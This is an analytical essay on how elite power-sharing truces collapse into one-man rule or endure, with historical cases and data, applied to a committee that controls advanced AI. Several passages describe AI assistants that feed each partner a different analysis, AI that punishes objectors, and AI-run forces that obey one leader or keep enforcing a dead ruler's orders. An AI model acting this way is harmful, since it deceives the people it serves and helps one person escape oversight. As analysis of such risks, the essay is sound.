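Even well-armed partners may fail to act together against a leader, and he can encourage this by controlling what each of them knows. If he meets them all in one council, they hear the same news and can judge his behaviour together. This keeps him fairly safe, because they have little reason to suspect him, but it gives him few chances to take more power. If he briefs them separately, some may believe he has broken the agreement while others think he has kept it, which makes it harder for them to combine against him. However, a misinformed faction may panic and remove him, so separate briefings suit a leader who would accept less security for more power.

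AI would make it easy to tell each partner a different story. If one member supplied all the partners' assistants, he could give each partner a different, plausible analysis that nobody compared with the others'. A record open to everyone, or assistants from several independent suppliers, would make such deception harder. AI therefore changes the models' assumption about secrecy, but whether secrecy becomes easier or harder depends on who controls the partners' sources of information.

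Partners may also know that the leader is cheating but wait for someone else to stop him. Whoever objects first risks prison or dismissal, while all the partners benefit if the objection succeeds. If a general is the only one who can restrain the president, he has to do it himself. If a strong ruling party could also do it, the general and the party's leaders may each wait for the other to act.

Suppose a member who can stop a power grab would lose 10 by doing so, but stopping it is worth 20 to every member, including him. If only one member can stop it, he will. If several can, each will act only if he thinks there is at least an even chance that nobody else will. If they are all equally likely to act, the chance that nobody does rises with their number, from 25% with two to 35% with three and 46% with ten.

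The coalition model leaves this problem out because it assumes that a group that wants to expel someone does so, and it therefore overstates how well a large committee would defend itself. A rebellion often needs more than one brave member, which the free-riding example leaves out. If it needs half the committee, additional members may add strength the rebels need. The two cases favour different committee sizes, and we can't tell from theory alone which would matter more for a committee that controlled AI.

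AI could change the result by changing how much a member loses by objecting. If a member could send an alarm safely and at once, and this loss fell from 10 to 2, the chance that all ten stayed silent would drop from 46% to about 8%. If the leader's AI could identify and punish objectors, and the loss rose to 16, that chance would be 78%. A committee could better protect itself by deciding in advance who must object, or by making some objections automatic. This leaves open whether AI systems could reliably carry out such a rule.

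### Observations that would favour each case

Peace among the partners and unanimous votes would both be very weak evidence of whether the allies can still remove a leader. They may leave him alone because he behaves well, or because they have no way to remove him.

A better test would be a serious dispute that the strongest partner lost. The oligarchy case would look stronger if he wanted to deploy a new AI model, the others refused, and he obeyed even though he would have gained by ignoring them. It would look stronger still if the partners had found a violation in their records and made him reverse it before he gained any lasting advantage. The models would also favour that case if several developers stayed close together through a period of very fast progress, or if a partner who fell behind could catch up within months.

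The dictatorship case would gain support if a leader repeatedly broke small rules and his colleagues did less about it each time. It would also gain support if decisions moved from regular meetings to informal ones while the rules stayed the same, as Boix and Svolik found under Stalin. A third sign would be the discovery that a partner had kept a much stronger model secret for longer than he would have needed to use it against the others.

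The most informative evidence about whether a leader still needs allies would come from a case in which he ordered AI-run forces to act against his partners and the human staff refused. If the order failed, people would still be part of his ruling coalition. If the forces carried it out anyway, the threat of rebellion, on which most of these models depend, would already be much weaker.

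## Truces that ended in one-man rule

When past truces broke down, the winner was the partner whom soldiers and officials followed, and he had often spent years winning them over.

### Rome's two triumvirates

Around 60 BC Pompey, Crassus and Caesar formed a private alliance against senators who were obstructing all three. Pompey, the most famous general of the day, wanted land for his veterans. Crassus, one of the richest men in Rome, wanted relief for allies who had bid too much for contracts to collect taxes. Caesar wanted to be consul, the highest annual office, and then to command an army. As consul in 59 he gave the other two what they wanted, and they helped him obtain a command in Gaul.

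Caesar, Pompey and Crassus shared offices and favours, while the Senate, courts and elections went on working. Each needed the others' votes, money or soldiers, and Pompey had married Caesar's daughter Julia. In 56 BC they renewed the deal on terms that gave each of them an army. Caesar kept Gaul for five more years, Pompey took Spain and Crassus took Syria. But Julia died in 54, and Crassus died a year later in a disastrous war with Parthia, the empire to the east. That left Pompey and Caesar, and Caesar had an experienced army that was devoted to him.

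People in Rome expected a war between Pompey and Caesar. In a letter of 50 BC, Marcus Caelius Rufus told the orator Cicero that Pompey would not let Caesar become consul again until he gave up his army, and that Caesar did not believe he would be safe without it. According to the historian Appian, the Senate voted by 370 to 22 that both should disarm. A consul hostile to Caesar ignored the vote and asked Pompey to take command of the troops in Italy. Caesar invaded Italy in January 49, defeated Pompey the following year, and made himself dictator for life in 44, shortly before a group of senators murdered him.

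In 43 BC, Caesar's heir Octavian made a more formal truce with Antony and Lepidus, two of Caesar's commanders. A law gave the three men joint power for five years, and they divided provinces and legions among themselves. At first they had common enemies in Caesar's assassins, whom they defeated in 42 BC. Antony then took the east and Octavian most of the west, while Lepidus ended up with Africa.

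The triumvirs' legal term ran out at the end of 38 BC, but all three went on ruling, and the next year Octavian and Antony renewed it for another five years. They also agreed to exchange forces. Antony handed over about 120 ships at once, but Octavian never sent most of the roughly 20,000 soldiers he had promised in return, and Antony could not force him to.

In 36 BC Lepidus helped Octavian conquer Sicily and then claimed the island for himself. Octavian won over Lepidus's troops, took his provinces and confined him. Antony might have objected in time, but he was in Parthia, losing much of his own army. He later complained that he had received no share of what Lepidus lost. Octavian defeated him at Actium in 31 BC and ruled alone for the rest of his life.

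Both Roman triumvirates lasted about seven years with three members and about four more with two. The formal agreement outlived the private one by a few months at most, if at all, though two cases prove little. In each, the loss of the third man left nobody to tip the balance against the stronger of the remaining two, as models of coalitions would predict.

### The Soviet Union after Lenin

Lenin suffered his first stroke in 1922 and died in January 1924. The Politburo governed in his place, and three of its members formed an alliance. Grigory Zinoviev led the party in Leningrad, Lev Kamenev led it in Moscow, and Joseph Stalin ran its central office as general secretary. They stayed allied because they feared Leon Trotsky, who commanded the Red Army.

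Stalin's office assigned officials to party posts all over the country, including the secretaries who ran the provinces. His colleagues saw this as clerical work. The provincial secretaries had a large say in who attended party congresses. The congresses elected the Central Committee, which chose the Politburo and the general secretary. So the officials Stalin appointed helped choose the people who could dismiss him.

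In notes he dictated during the winter of 1922–23, Lenin warned that Stalin had gathered enormous power and advised the party to remove him. The leaders discussed this advice in May 1924, and Zinoviev and Kamenev spoke up for Stalin because Trotsky worried them more. By December 1925 they had changed their minds. Kamenev told a party congress that Stalin could not unite the leadership, but their side lost the vote 559 to 65.

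Stalin's next partner, Nikolai Bukharin, helped him defeat Trotsky, Zinoviev and Kamenev. In 1928 Bukharin secretly visited Kamenev to warn him about Stalin. By the end of 1930 Bukharin and his allies had also lost their Politburo seats. Stalin later had Zinoviev, Kamenev and Bukharin shot, and one of his agents killed Trotsky. Zinoviev, Kamenev and Bukharin had each seen the threat only after helping Stalin remove the people who could have stopped him.

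Stalin had beaten every rival faction within about eight years of becoming general secretary, but Boix and Svolik think his colleagues could still have unseated him until the purges of 1936–38. How long power-sharing lasted depends on which of these is taken as its end.

Other rulers have begun as Stalin did, by giving posts to loyal people. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, trace the order in which 466 authoritarian leaders took control of their parties, governments and armed forces. Among those who tried to control civilian institutions, 166 began with loyal appointments, 83% of them in their first year. Only seven leaders began with purges alone in the armed forces, and they lasted less than four years on average, compared with 16 years for leaders who purged officers as a second step. Some of that difference arises because leaders who fall quickly never reach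 a second step. Still, a partner who waited for arrests before becoming alarmed would usually be reacting late.

### The Soviet Union after Stalin

When Stalin died in March 1953, his lieutenants divided his powers. Georgy Malenkov led the government, Lavrentii Beria the police and Nikita Khrushchev the party's central office. All of them had lived in fear of Stalin, and none wanted to live under another dictator.

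Beria was the obvious danger, since he controlled the secret police and its troops. Khrushchev sounded out the others one at a time, and in June, less than four months after Stalin's death, army officers arrested Beria at a meeting of the leadership. His colleagues had not waited for proof that he was planning a coup. A court sentenced him to death in December. The arrest was possible because the country had a second armed force. Beria's men guarded the Kremlin, so the plotters had to bring in army officers who did not answer to him.

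Removing Beria helped Khrushchev, who now had Stalin's old power over appointments. Malenkov lost the premiership in 1955. In June 1957 the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, voted seven to four to remove Khrushchev. He replied that only the Central Committee could do that. Military aircraft flew its members to Moscow, where they backed him and expelled his main opponents from the leadership. Four months later he dismissed Marshal Zhukov, the defence minister who had helped save him. In 1958 he became premier as well, after four or five years of equal power-sharing.

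But Khrushchev's colleagues could still remove him. He angered officials by splitting regional party committees in two and limiting how long people could stay in their posts. In 1964 Leonid Brezhnev and other colleagues spent months gathering support, and the head of the KGB, the security service, joined them. Khrushchev's son passed on a warning, but his father did little about it. In October the plotters called Khrushchev back from holiday, confronted him and got him to resign. The Central Committee accepted his resignation the next day, and he retired on a pension.

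The Central Committee that removed Khrushchev in 1964 had rescued him seven years earlier. Its members stayed loyal while he seemed likely to protect their careers, so control of appointments gave him less security than it gave Stalin, who backed it with terror. The committee also decided that one person should no longer lead both the party and the government. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda find that Brezhnev then led the party for 18 years without making any of the eight kinds of power grab they track. Their assessment may be generous, since he promoted old associates, but his colleagues kept their posts and their lives.

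### China after Mao

Extreme personal power can shrink again, as Mao Zedong's did. In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Geddes, Wright and Frantz score each leader's personal power from 0 to 1, using signs such as control over appointments, the ruling party and the security forces. Mao's score rose modestly in the 1950s and fell after the Great Leap Forward, his failed drive to industrialise. It then climbed steeply during the Cultural Revolution, when he turned crowds and the army against his own party, and dropped as his health failed in the 1970s.

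The leaders who followed Mao, many of whom he had purged, wanted protection from another leader like him. They divided policy areas among the Politburo's Standing Committee. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. By the early 2000s, leaders aged 68 or more were expected to retire at the next party congress, and a successor was supposed to be in place years ahead. Jiang Zemin handed over the party leadership in 2002 and Hu Jintao in 2012. Rival factions and influential retired leaders gave both men reasons to comply.

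Svolik's chapter *When and Why Institutions Contribute to Authoritarian Stability* (2012) describes Xi Jinping, then about to take over, as oddly constrained for a dictator. He would be expected to serve at most two terms and to answer to party bodies that balanced two main coalitions.

Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign brought down a former security chief, leading generals and thousands of lesser officials. Xi chaired new committees that took over policy from the premier's government, and in 2017 he promoted no obvious successor. In March 2018 China's legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to two. Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022, aged 69, with a Standing Committee of his allies.

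Foreign scholars and journalists followed each step as it happened. Nobody outside the leadership knows how many of Xi's colleagues objected, but the anti-corruption campaign gave those who did reasons to keep quiet. Corruption was so common that investigators could find something against almost anyone, and each arrest looked like law enforcement. Many observers also believe party elders had wanted a stronger leader after Hu.

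Scholars disagree about whether China's succession norms ever bound its leaders. In *Authoritarian Resilience* (2003), Andrew Nathan argued that succession increasingly followed rules, and the orderly handover of 2012 seemed to support him. Joseph Fewsmith, in *Rethinking Chinese Politics* (2021), argues that the rules were always weak and that leaders still depended on placing their supporters in key posts.

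A good deal of evidence supports Fewsmith's view. Deng Xiaoping dominated the 1980s without ever holding the top party post, and in 1987 the leadership secretly agreed to refer major questions to him. He and other elders removed two party leaders, in 1987 and 1989, with little regard for procedure. In 1997 the party retired Jiang's rival Qiao Shi for being over 70, while Jiang stayed on at 71. The term limit applied only to the presidency, a largely ceremonial office, and not to the leadership of the party or the armed forces. In a 1981 resolution quoted in Svolik's chapter, the party itself had acknowledged that the rules it drew up for internal democracy under Mao "lacked due authority".

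The handovers of 2002 and 2012 can't show whether norms constrained China's leaders, because Jiang and Hu both faced rivals strong enough to make staying on risky and might have left anyway. Xi was the first leader since Deng strong enough to ignore the rules, and he did. This favours the view that the norms were weak, although they may have delayed him. Shared leadership lasted about 40 years if counted from Mao's death to 2018, or 16 if counted from the first orderly handover in 2002.

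### How authoritarian leaders lose power

These examples come from only three countries, and so few cases could be used to support almost any conclusion. Larger data sets give a better idea of how often partners manage to remove a leader.

Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counts 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 by "nonconstitutional" means. He excludes natural deaths, elections, hereditary successions and votes by ruling bodies. For 303 of the leaders he could establish what happened:

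- Insiders from the leader's circle, government or security forces removed 205 of them, or 68%.
- Popular uprisings removed 32.
- Another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise.
- Assassins killed 20.
- Foreign intervention removed 16.

The 68% figure is strong evidence that colleagues have been more dangerous to authoritarian leaders than crowds have. It doesn't mean that a leader who breaks a truce has a 68% chance of being overthrown. The figure leaves out leaders who died of natural causes, including Stalin and Mao, who had made themselves safe from their colleagues. It also doesn't distinguish partners who were defending a truce from ambitious men who were breaking one. Beria's fall would not count, because he was not the leader.

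Distinguishing a coup from a vote also takes judgement. Svolik classes Khrushchev as removed by insiders acting outside the constitution, although the Central Committee approved his removal. Someone who took the vote at face value would not class it that way.

Svolik's model of power grabs and coups implies that only a few leaders will complete Stalin's journey from first among equals to unchallengeable ruler.

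### Which founding groups end up under one person

When one leader takes over his colleagues' powers, political scientists call it personalization. Geddes and colleagues ask why it happens in some regimes and not in others. Their data, from an earlier article (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014), cover 280 authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2010.

They argue that a united founding group can bargain with its leader as a bloc and credibly threaten to remove him, while the leader of a divided group can buy off or eliminate its members one by one. They could not observe unity directly, so they used signs of it from before the group took power. A party that had already fought elections or led a revolution suggests unity. A regime leader who had ranked no higher than major suggests a badly divided army, since senior officers in a disciplined army would not obey him. A popular uprising that the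 army failed to stop also suggests a badly divided army.

About 41% of first leaders increased their personal power within three years. The table divides these leaders in two ways, by party and by army.

| Founding group | First leaders who gained power within three years | Average rise in score after three years | Average rise after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing party | 32% | 0.053 | 0.089 |
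| No existing party | 47% | 0.098 | 0.163 |
| Highly divided army | 54% | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Other armies | 38% | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The differences are substantial and go in the expected direction, but unity may not have caused them, because countries with divided armies differ from others in many ways. An old party doesn't always prevent one-man rule, as Stalin and Mao showed.

A regime's first leader gains more than twice as much personal power in his first three years as later leaders do in theirs. Geddes and colleagues suggest that he can start issuing decrees and filling posts at once, while the rest of the ruling group takes time to grasp what he is doing. Later leaders face groups that have learned from experience. Early gains also tend to last. Among first leaders who survived at least three years, those with the highest early scores for personal power ruled for 14.7 years on average, and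 those with the lowest for 7.8.

The Soviet leaders after Stalin fit this pattern because they removed Beria quickly and Khrushchev eventually. Xi doesn't fit it, since he came to power more than 60 years after the regime began. The data stop before his rule, so they can't show whether he is a rare exception or part of a change.

A truce over AI would probably begin with less unity than an established political party has. Company heads who had spent years competing would have no shared organisation or habit of acting together if a president suddenly put them on a committee with his officials. If the committee resembles past founding groups, the first few months would matter most, and its members would benefit from settling early who may appoint whom.

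### Parties and survival

A ruling party can also make power-sharing last by offering its members the prospect of promotion. A minister who expects a better post in five years has less reason to plot today. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that this works only if the ruler gives up his absolute control over appointments and lets the party decide who rises. Otherwise the minister has no reason to believe he will get the better post. Stalin used his control over the party's promotions to end power-sharing and rule alone.

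Magaloni compares how long different kinds of regime survived between 1950 and 2000, using a sample with 4,393 years of authoritarian rule. A regime is military if an active officer heads the government, single-party if one party holds every seat in the legislature, and hegemonic-party if other parties hold some seats but cannot realistically win power. Half of the military regimes ended within five years and more than 90% within ten. Half of the hegemonic-party regimes lasted 20 years, and half of the single-party regimes about 30.

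The ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. Magaloni also reports that single-party regimes stayed the same from one year to the next about 95% of the time, and military regimes about 90%. If those rates were constant, 60% of single-party regimes and 33% of military ones would last ten years. Her survival curves show 95% of single-party regimes and less than 10% of military ones lasting that long. Regimes may be more fragile at some ages than at others, but a gap this large is a reason not to rely on either set of numbers.

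Her figures also measure how long a type of regime lasts, not how long a truce lasts. China counts as a single-party regime even in the years when Mao's rule was most personal. Many other single-party regimes count as having ended in the 1990s only because they let other parties into the legislature, sometimes without giving up power. So the figures support the claim that parties help regimes last, but only indirectly support the claim that parties keep power shared.

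### The truces that nobody remembers

Truces that collapse are better known than truces that hold, because they lead to wars, trials and biographies rather than just minutes of meetings. Most people have heard of Caesar, Stalin and Mao, but far fewer know of Sangoulé Lamizana, who ruled Burkina Faso for 14 years without making any of the power grabs that Escribà-Folch and Timoneda looked for.

If historians write more about truces that collapse than about truces that hold, readers can badly overestimate how often truces fail. Suppose that 50 of 100 truces end in one-man rule, and that historians write about 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. A reader would find 45 collapses and five successes, and conclude that 90% of truces fail.

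Researchers can make similar mistakes. Baturo and Olar, who study how autocrats dismiss and reshuffle officials, point out that scholars tend to describe relations among the elite as conflict, although they are often mundane and nonviolent. An autocrat may dismiss a minister to purge a rival or just because the minister was bad at his job.

Measuring the failure rate of truces would require listing them when they begin and following all of them to the end. Geddes and colleagues come close because they start with every regime in their period, but they don't provide that rate. They found that 41% of first leaders increased their personal power within three years, but many of the other 59% were not sharing power. Suharto of Indonesia, for example, faced little constraint from the start. Others may have fallen before they could take more power. Similarly, 93 of Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's 466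 leaders never made a recorded power grab, but apart from Brezhnev and Lamizana they lasted only 2.7 years on average.

Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a truce. Meng, Paine and Powell (2022), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, say that a ruler shares power only if breaking the deal would hurt him. Merely handing out money and offices doesn't qualify, because he can take them back without consequence. By that standard some famous deals that collapsed were never truces, and leaving them out would make real power-sharing look more durable. But if researchers declared every failed truce a false one, no truce could ever count as a failure. They would have to judge each deal by what the partners could do when they made it, not by how it ended.

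### How far the record applies to advanced AI

None of the rulers in these data had AI that could replace soldiers and officials, so the data can't be used to estimate the probability that a truce over AI would hold, but some of the patterns seem likely to carry over. Control of appointments was dangerous because it looked routine and because officials could later protect the man who appointed them. The right to choose which AI models run ministries and armies could be dangerous in the same way. Partners who concentrated on their strongest visible rival, as Zinoviev and Kamenev did with Trotsky, would probably miss the danger again.

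The survival times apply less well to transformative AI. Octavian needed about 12 years to outlast both partners, and Xi waited more than five years before he abolished the term limit. Their colleagues had time to respond, though they didn't use it well. If AI improved fast enough to change the balance of power in months, partners might have to act as quickly as Beria's colleagues did, with less understanding of the threat.

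Personal rule has also tended to weaken along with the ruler. Mao's colleagues restored shared leadership after he died, and the Soviet leaders did the same after Stalin's death. AI systems that kept enforcing a dead leader's orders could prevent a return to shared leadership.

Svolik found that coups removed 68% of the dictators who lost power by non-constitutional means. This is the figure most likely to mislead about rule after transformative AI, because those plotters could seek help from people who served the leader. Khrushchev's colleagues needed the head of the KGB to remove him in 1964, and they could not have recruited an AI that obeyed only Khrushchev.

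## Pacts that lasted, and pacts that let more people in

The nobles of Venice shared power for about five centuries without losing it to one of their own. Pacts in Genoa, Chile, Colombia and England also kept the strongest partner in check, for periods of 16 years to more than three centuries. Some of these pacts later gave power to people outside the original group, while others continued to exclude them.

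### Venice

Venice's head of state, the doge, held office for life. In principle the citizens elected him, but in practice a few families passed the office among themselves. Puga and Trefler, in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, find that every doge from 810 to 1032 was related to another doge, and that most belonged to one of three dynasties.

Merchants who had got rich from overseas trade ended this. A silk merchant became doge in 1032 after a revolt, and from then on a doge could not appoint his successor and had to obey two judges. In 1172 a mob murdered a doge whose expedition against Constantinople had failed, and the leading merchants used the vacancy to create a parliament, the Great Council. It elected six advisers whom the doge had to consult on every important decision. Each new doge also swore a public oath listing things he could not do, and the council added to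 the list at every election. By 1192 the doge could hardly act without the six advisers' consent.

For the next century the Great Council was fairly open. Between the early 1260s and the mid-1290s, 47 of its 162 families lost all their seats, and 50 new families took 13% of all seats. About 1.2% of families dropped out each year, a rate that would remove 45% of them in 50 years.

The older families wanted to stop this. Four motions to give them permanent control failed between 1286 and 1296, but in February 1297 they won. Anyone who had sat in the Great Council during the previous four years would keep his seat if 12 of the 40 members of a smaller council approved. Most newcomers faced serious obstacles. By 1323 a man could sit only if his father and grandfather had done so. The share of families dropping out each year fell to 0.14%, or about 7% over 50 years.

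Historians call this the Serrata, or closure, but at first it more than doubled the council's membership, from an average of 415 to about 950. Of the 257 families on the council in 1323, 107 had held no seats just before the closure. Puga and Trefler argue that the richest families were buying off the people most able to threaten them. The enlarged nobility then also shut everyone else out of the most valuable trade by allowing only nobles to bid for the use of the state galleys that carried it.

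Some of those left out fought back. In 1300 a popular commoner named Boccono entered the council chamber with 11 associates, apparently to murder several members, and the authorities executed all 12 that night. An armed rising in 1310 came closer to success but failed because a plotter betrayed it and a storm kept two groups of rebels from coordinating. Historians disagree about whether the rebels were angry about the closure or had personal and family grudges. The nobles responded within a month by creating the Council of Ten, a secret security committee drawn from the most powerful families. In 1355 the Ten defeated a doge, Marin Falier, who was trying to overthrow the Great Council.

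The pact survived attacks from outsiders and from its own head of state, and ended only when Napoleon's army threatened the city in 1797. It should have been hard for such a large group to police itself, because each noble could leave the effort and risk to others. *Constraining Elites* argues that dispersed power, complicated elections, term limits and oaths of office gave the nobles reasons to monitor one another. The Council of Ten was also specifically responsible for stopping plots.

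### Genoa's hired peacekeeper

Genoa had no ruler to restrain when its residents formed a government in the late 1090s. Two clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, had most of the ships and fighting men. Greif's *Building a State* argues that each clan kept the peace because it feared the other's strength and would lose its share of the gains from their joint piracy if they fought.

This peace discouraged the clans from making the city richer. Foreign rulers sometimes granted Genoa trading privileges, such as lower customs duties, but Genoa then had to stop raiding them. More privileges meant less income from piracy to share and a richer city to fight over. The clans therefore acquired few privileges until 1154, when the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa marched into Italy and gave them a common enemy. Over the next nine years, Genoa's long-distance trade reached as much as 14 times its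 1155 level. But when the threat faded in 1164, the clans went to war over the proceeds and fought on and off for 30 years.

In 1194 another emperor demanded Genoa's help in conquering Sicily. The Carmadinos refused to cooperate without a change in the system, and the emperor's agent proposed a podestà, a well-paid outsider who governed the city as judge, administrator and military commander, usually for one year. The Genoese liked the arrangement enough to keep it after they fell out with the emperor.

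Historians have found it hard to explain how a podestà could pacify two armed clans without becoming a dictator. Greif argues that the podestà was weaker than either clan but strong enough to decide a fight between them. Suppose the clans have strengths of 11 and 10 and the podestà has 3. If the stronger clan attacks, he and the weaker clan have 13 against its 11, so the attack fails. If he helped the stronger clan win instead, he would be left alone with a clan of 11 and couldn't force it to reward him, so he does better to defend the weaker clan and draw his salary.

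A podestà with a strength below 1 would not help the weaker clan. One with a strength of 12 could force either clan to pay him, so he might sell his support to an attacker. These numbers are invented, but a trio with strengths of 11, 10 and 3 is also stable under Acemoglu and colleagues' coalition rules.

Genoa made it hard for a podestà to take sides. A council drawn from different districts chose him. Neither he nor his close relatives could marry, trade, buy property or even socialise there, and he moved from one quarter to another until the city built him a house. At the end of his term he had to stay for 15 days while auditors examined his conduct. He then paid any fines, left with his soldiers, and could not return for several years.

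The system lasted about 145 years. By 1314 Genoa's trade was more than 46 times what it had been in 1160. But the podestà had no reason to break up the clans, which kept fortifying their houses and feuding so violently that people killed each other in churches. The richer the city became, the more a clan could gain by seizing it. Families outside the clans also became rich enough to form their own armed factions. The podestà could no longer hold the balance after 1339, and Genoa had 39 revolts and civil wars in the next 200 years.

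### Chile's junta

In September 1973 the commanders of Chile's army, navy, air force and national police overthrew the elected government and formed a junta. The army's commander, Augusto Pinochet, became president the following year. In *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, Barros disputes the usual view that Pinochet then ruled alone, using verbatim minutes of the junta's secret meetings that a retired officer lent him.

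From 1974 the junta could act only by unanimous vote, so although Pinochet ran the executive, any of the other three members could block a law he wanted. Barros says the navy and air force commanders later stopped Pinochet from taking over lawmaking as well. The constitution of 1980 was their compromise. It kept the junta as the legislature but created a constitutional court that could overrule the junta. It also required a plebiscite on whether the junta's candidate should serve another eight years as president.

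The constitution left the military in charge, and *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* records that opponents of the regime called it a façade. But the junta could no longer set all the rules of the plebiscite. In 1985 the court ruled that an independent electoral tribunal had to oversee the vote, which made fraud much harder.

Pinochet was the candidate, and about 56% of voters rejected him on 5 October 1988. Kornbluh (2013), in *Oscars*, describes declassified American records showing that Pinochet had intended to use violence to annul a defeat. According to the US Defense Intelligence Agency report *Chilean Junta Meeting The Night*, he asked the junta that night for extraordinary powers so that troops could seize the capital. The air force commander, Fernando Matthei, refused, telling him he had had his chance and lost. The police chief and General Gordon, who represented Pinochet's own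 army, also refused. BBC's *Chile's Gen Pinochet 'tried to cling to power' in 1988* notes that the account came from an informant, so the details may be wrong. Pinochet accepted the result, and a civilian government took office in March 1990.

This would favour the oligarchy case, because the strongest partner lost a serious dispute and gave way. But the unanimity rule was only part of the reason. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that officials leaked the plan to American agents and election monitors, then refused to carry it out in the face of overwhelming public opposition. Matthei might have answered differently if the vote had been close and the streets quiet.

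The rule had also not protected Matthei's predecessor, Gustavo Leigh, who had opposed Pinochet for years. In 1978 Pinochet forced him out with the consent of the other two commanders. But the air force kept its seat and its veto, and Matthei stood up to Pinochet ten years later. *Personalization and Institutional Constraints* (2001) goes further and argues that collective regimes can be as cohesive and stable as personal ones.

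None of this protected ordinary Chileans. Barros finds that before 1980 nothing restrained the junta when its members agreed, and the courts failed to protect people during the massive repression that followed the coup.

### Colombia's National Front

Colombia's pact was between two political parties and specified what each would get. From 1948, supporters of the Liberal and Conservative parties fought a civil war, known as La Violencia, that killed roughly 200,000 people. General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla took power in 1953 and began to build a following of his own. The leaders of the two parties met in Spain in 1956 and again in 1957, after he had lost power, and agreed to share the government. Voters approved the main terms in a plebiscite in December 1957.

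The parties alternated in the presidency every four years. They divided Congress, the cabinet, the Supreme Court and most public jobs equally. Most laws needed two-thirds of the votes in Congress, so neither party could pass them alone. Nobody could hold elected office except as a Liberal or a Conservative. Between 1958 and 1974 each party supplied two presidents, and all four handed over power on time.

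The formula fixed how many posts each party received, so a president couldn't fill the government with his own party's supporters. It also made it easier for a party to wait for the presidency, because the party still had half the cabinet and knew when its turn would come. The final years should have been the most dangerous, because a partner who cheats just before a deal expires has few future benefits to lose. A 1968 reform reduced this danger by ending the arrangement in stages, and both parties continued to share the cabinet after 1974.

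This peace put outsiders at a disadvantage. A politician from outside the pact had to run under the label of one of the two parties, and could run for president only when it was that party's turn. Rojas did this in 1970, as a Conservative, and lost to the official candidate by less than two percentage points. Many of his supporters believed the government had stolen the election, and some of them helped found a guerrilla movement, M-19, named after the date of the vote. Two larger guerrilla groups, the FARC and the ELN, had emerged in the 1960s. Quarrels over land and the example of the Cuban revolution would probably have produced guerrillas anyway, but the pact gave them a good argument that elections were useless. The government did not make peace with the FARC until 2016.

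### England after 1688

In November 1688 William of Orange, the leading figure in the Dutch Republic, invaded England at the invitation of several English politicians, and King James II fled. Parliament offered the throne to William and his wife Mary. The Bill of Rights of 1689 then declared that the crown could not suspend laws, raise taxes or keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent.

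Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that these limits made the crown's promises believable, especially those to repay debts. Earlier kings had forced subjects to lend and then failed to repay them on time. After 1688 people lent willingly, and government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years.

But a king who accepts a rule can also revoke it. Meng's *Accessing the State* discusses a study in which Gary Cox argues that Parliament also gained control over how the government spent its taxes. Parliament had a similar hold over the army, because officers' legal power to punish mutiny lapsed unless Parliament kept renewing it. A king who dismissed Parliament for good would therefore soon have had trouble paying and disciplining his soldiers.

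Meng concludes that rules bind a ruler only when they give other powerful people the means to remove him. Rulers who take power in a weak position are the most likely to accept such rules. Suppose a new ruler and a rival faction have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. A fight now would destroy a fifth of the total and leave 160 for the winner. The faction has a 90% chance of winning, so a fight is worth 144 to it. Next year its chance could be anywhere from zero to 90%, with an average of 45%. The ruler would then give it only what it could win by force, which averages 36 (45% of the 80 left after a fight). Even if he hands over all of this year's 100, the faction can expect only 136 from peace, so it fights.

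Now suppose he also gives it a ministry that keeps next year's chance from falling below 20%. The average rises to 55% and the expected payment to 44, so peace is worth 144, just enough to prevent a fight. The ruler gets nothing this year but can expect 56 next year, more than the 16 a fight would have been worth to him. William's position was somewhat similar. He was a foreigner with a new throne, and he needed English taxes for a war with France.

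Several scholars doubt that the written limits did much. Gregory Clark's *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996) found no sign in private rents and returns that property had become safer after 1688. David Stasavage's *Partisan Politics and Public Debt* (2007) found that the government borrowed more cheaply when the Whigs, the party closest to its creditors, controlled Parliament. If the rules alone had reassured lenders, the party in power should have mattered less. In *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?* (2011), Steven Pincus and James Robinson agree that the revolution mattered but think it did so by shifting power towards Parliament and the Whigs.

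These criticisms weaken North and Weingast's argument more than those of Cox and Meng, which already depend on who controlled the money. They also don't change the fact that no British monarch since has governed without Parliament.

The settlement left most people out. It barred Catholics from the throne, and other laws kept them out of public office. Most men and all women had no vote. Parliament began to broaden the electorate substantially in 1832, but most men still had no vote after that reform.

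### Two theories of why pacts widen

In *Elite Settlements* (1987), Michael Burton and John Higley argue that rivals make lasting deals after a conflict that has badly hurt all of them and that none has won. A new crisis then threatens to restart the fighting. Experienced leaders negotiate quickly and mostly in secret, write down the agreement, and persuade their followers to accept it. Once the rivals no longer fear for their lives or property, they can safely let the public choose between them. Burton and Higley think this makes democracy possible but doesn't guarantee it.

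In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast argue that most societies have kept the peace by giving powerful people privileges that they would lose in a war. They name three "doorstep conditions" that bring such a society close to opening up. Members of the elite must obey the law in their dealings with each other. Organisations, including the state, must outlive the people who founded them. The elite must control the military jointly, so that no faction has its own army. Privileges that once depended on personal connections can then become general rights within the elite. Extending a general right to more people is easier than bargaining over each person's favours, and the elite may profit from extending it.

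The requirement about organisations is harder to meet than it sounds. Meng reports that almost half of the ruling parties in dominant-party regimes between 1946 and 2008 did not survive their founding leader's death or departure.

The table compares the five pacts with both theories. Historians could dispute several of the entries.

| Pact | Costly stalemate first? | Law bound the partners? | Organisations outlived founders? | Joint control of the military? | Duration | Outsiders let in? |
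|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice, from 1297 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 500 years | Rarely |
| Genoa, from 1194 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | 145 years | Some forced their way in |
| Chile, from 1973 | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | 16 years | Yes, in 1990 |
| Colombia, from 1958 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | 16 years, as planned | Only as it ended |
| England, from 1689 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Over 300 years | Slowly, mostly after 1832 |

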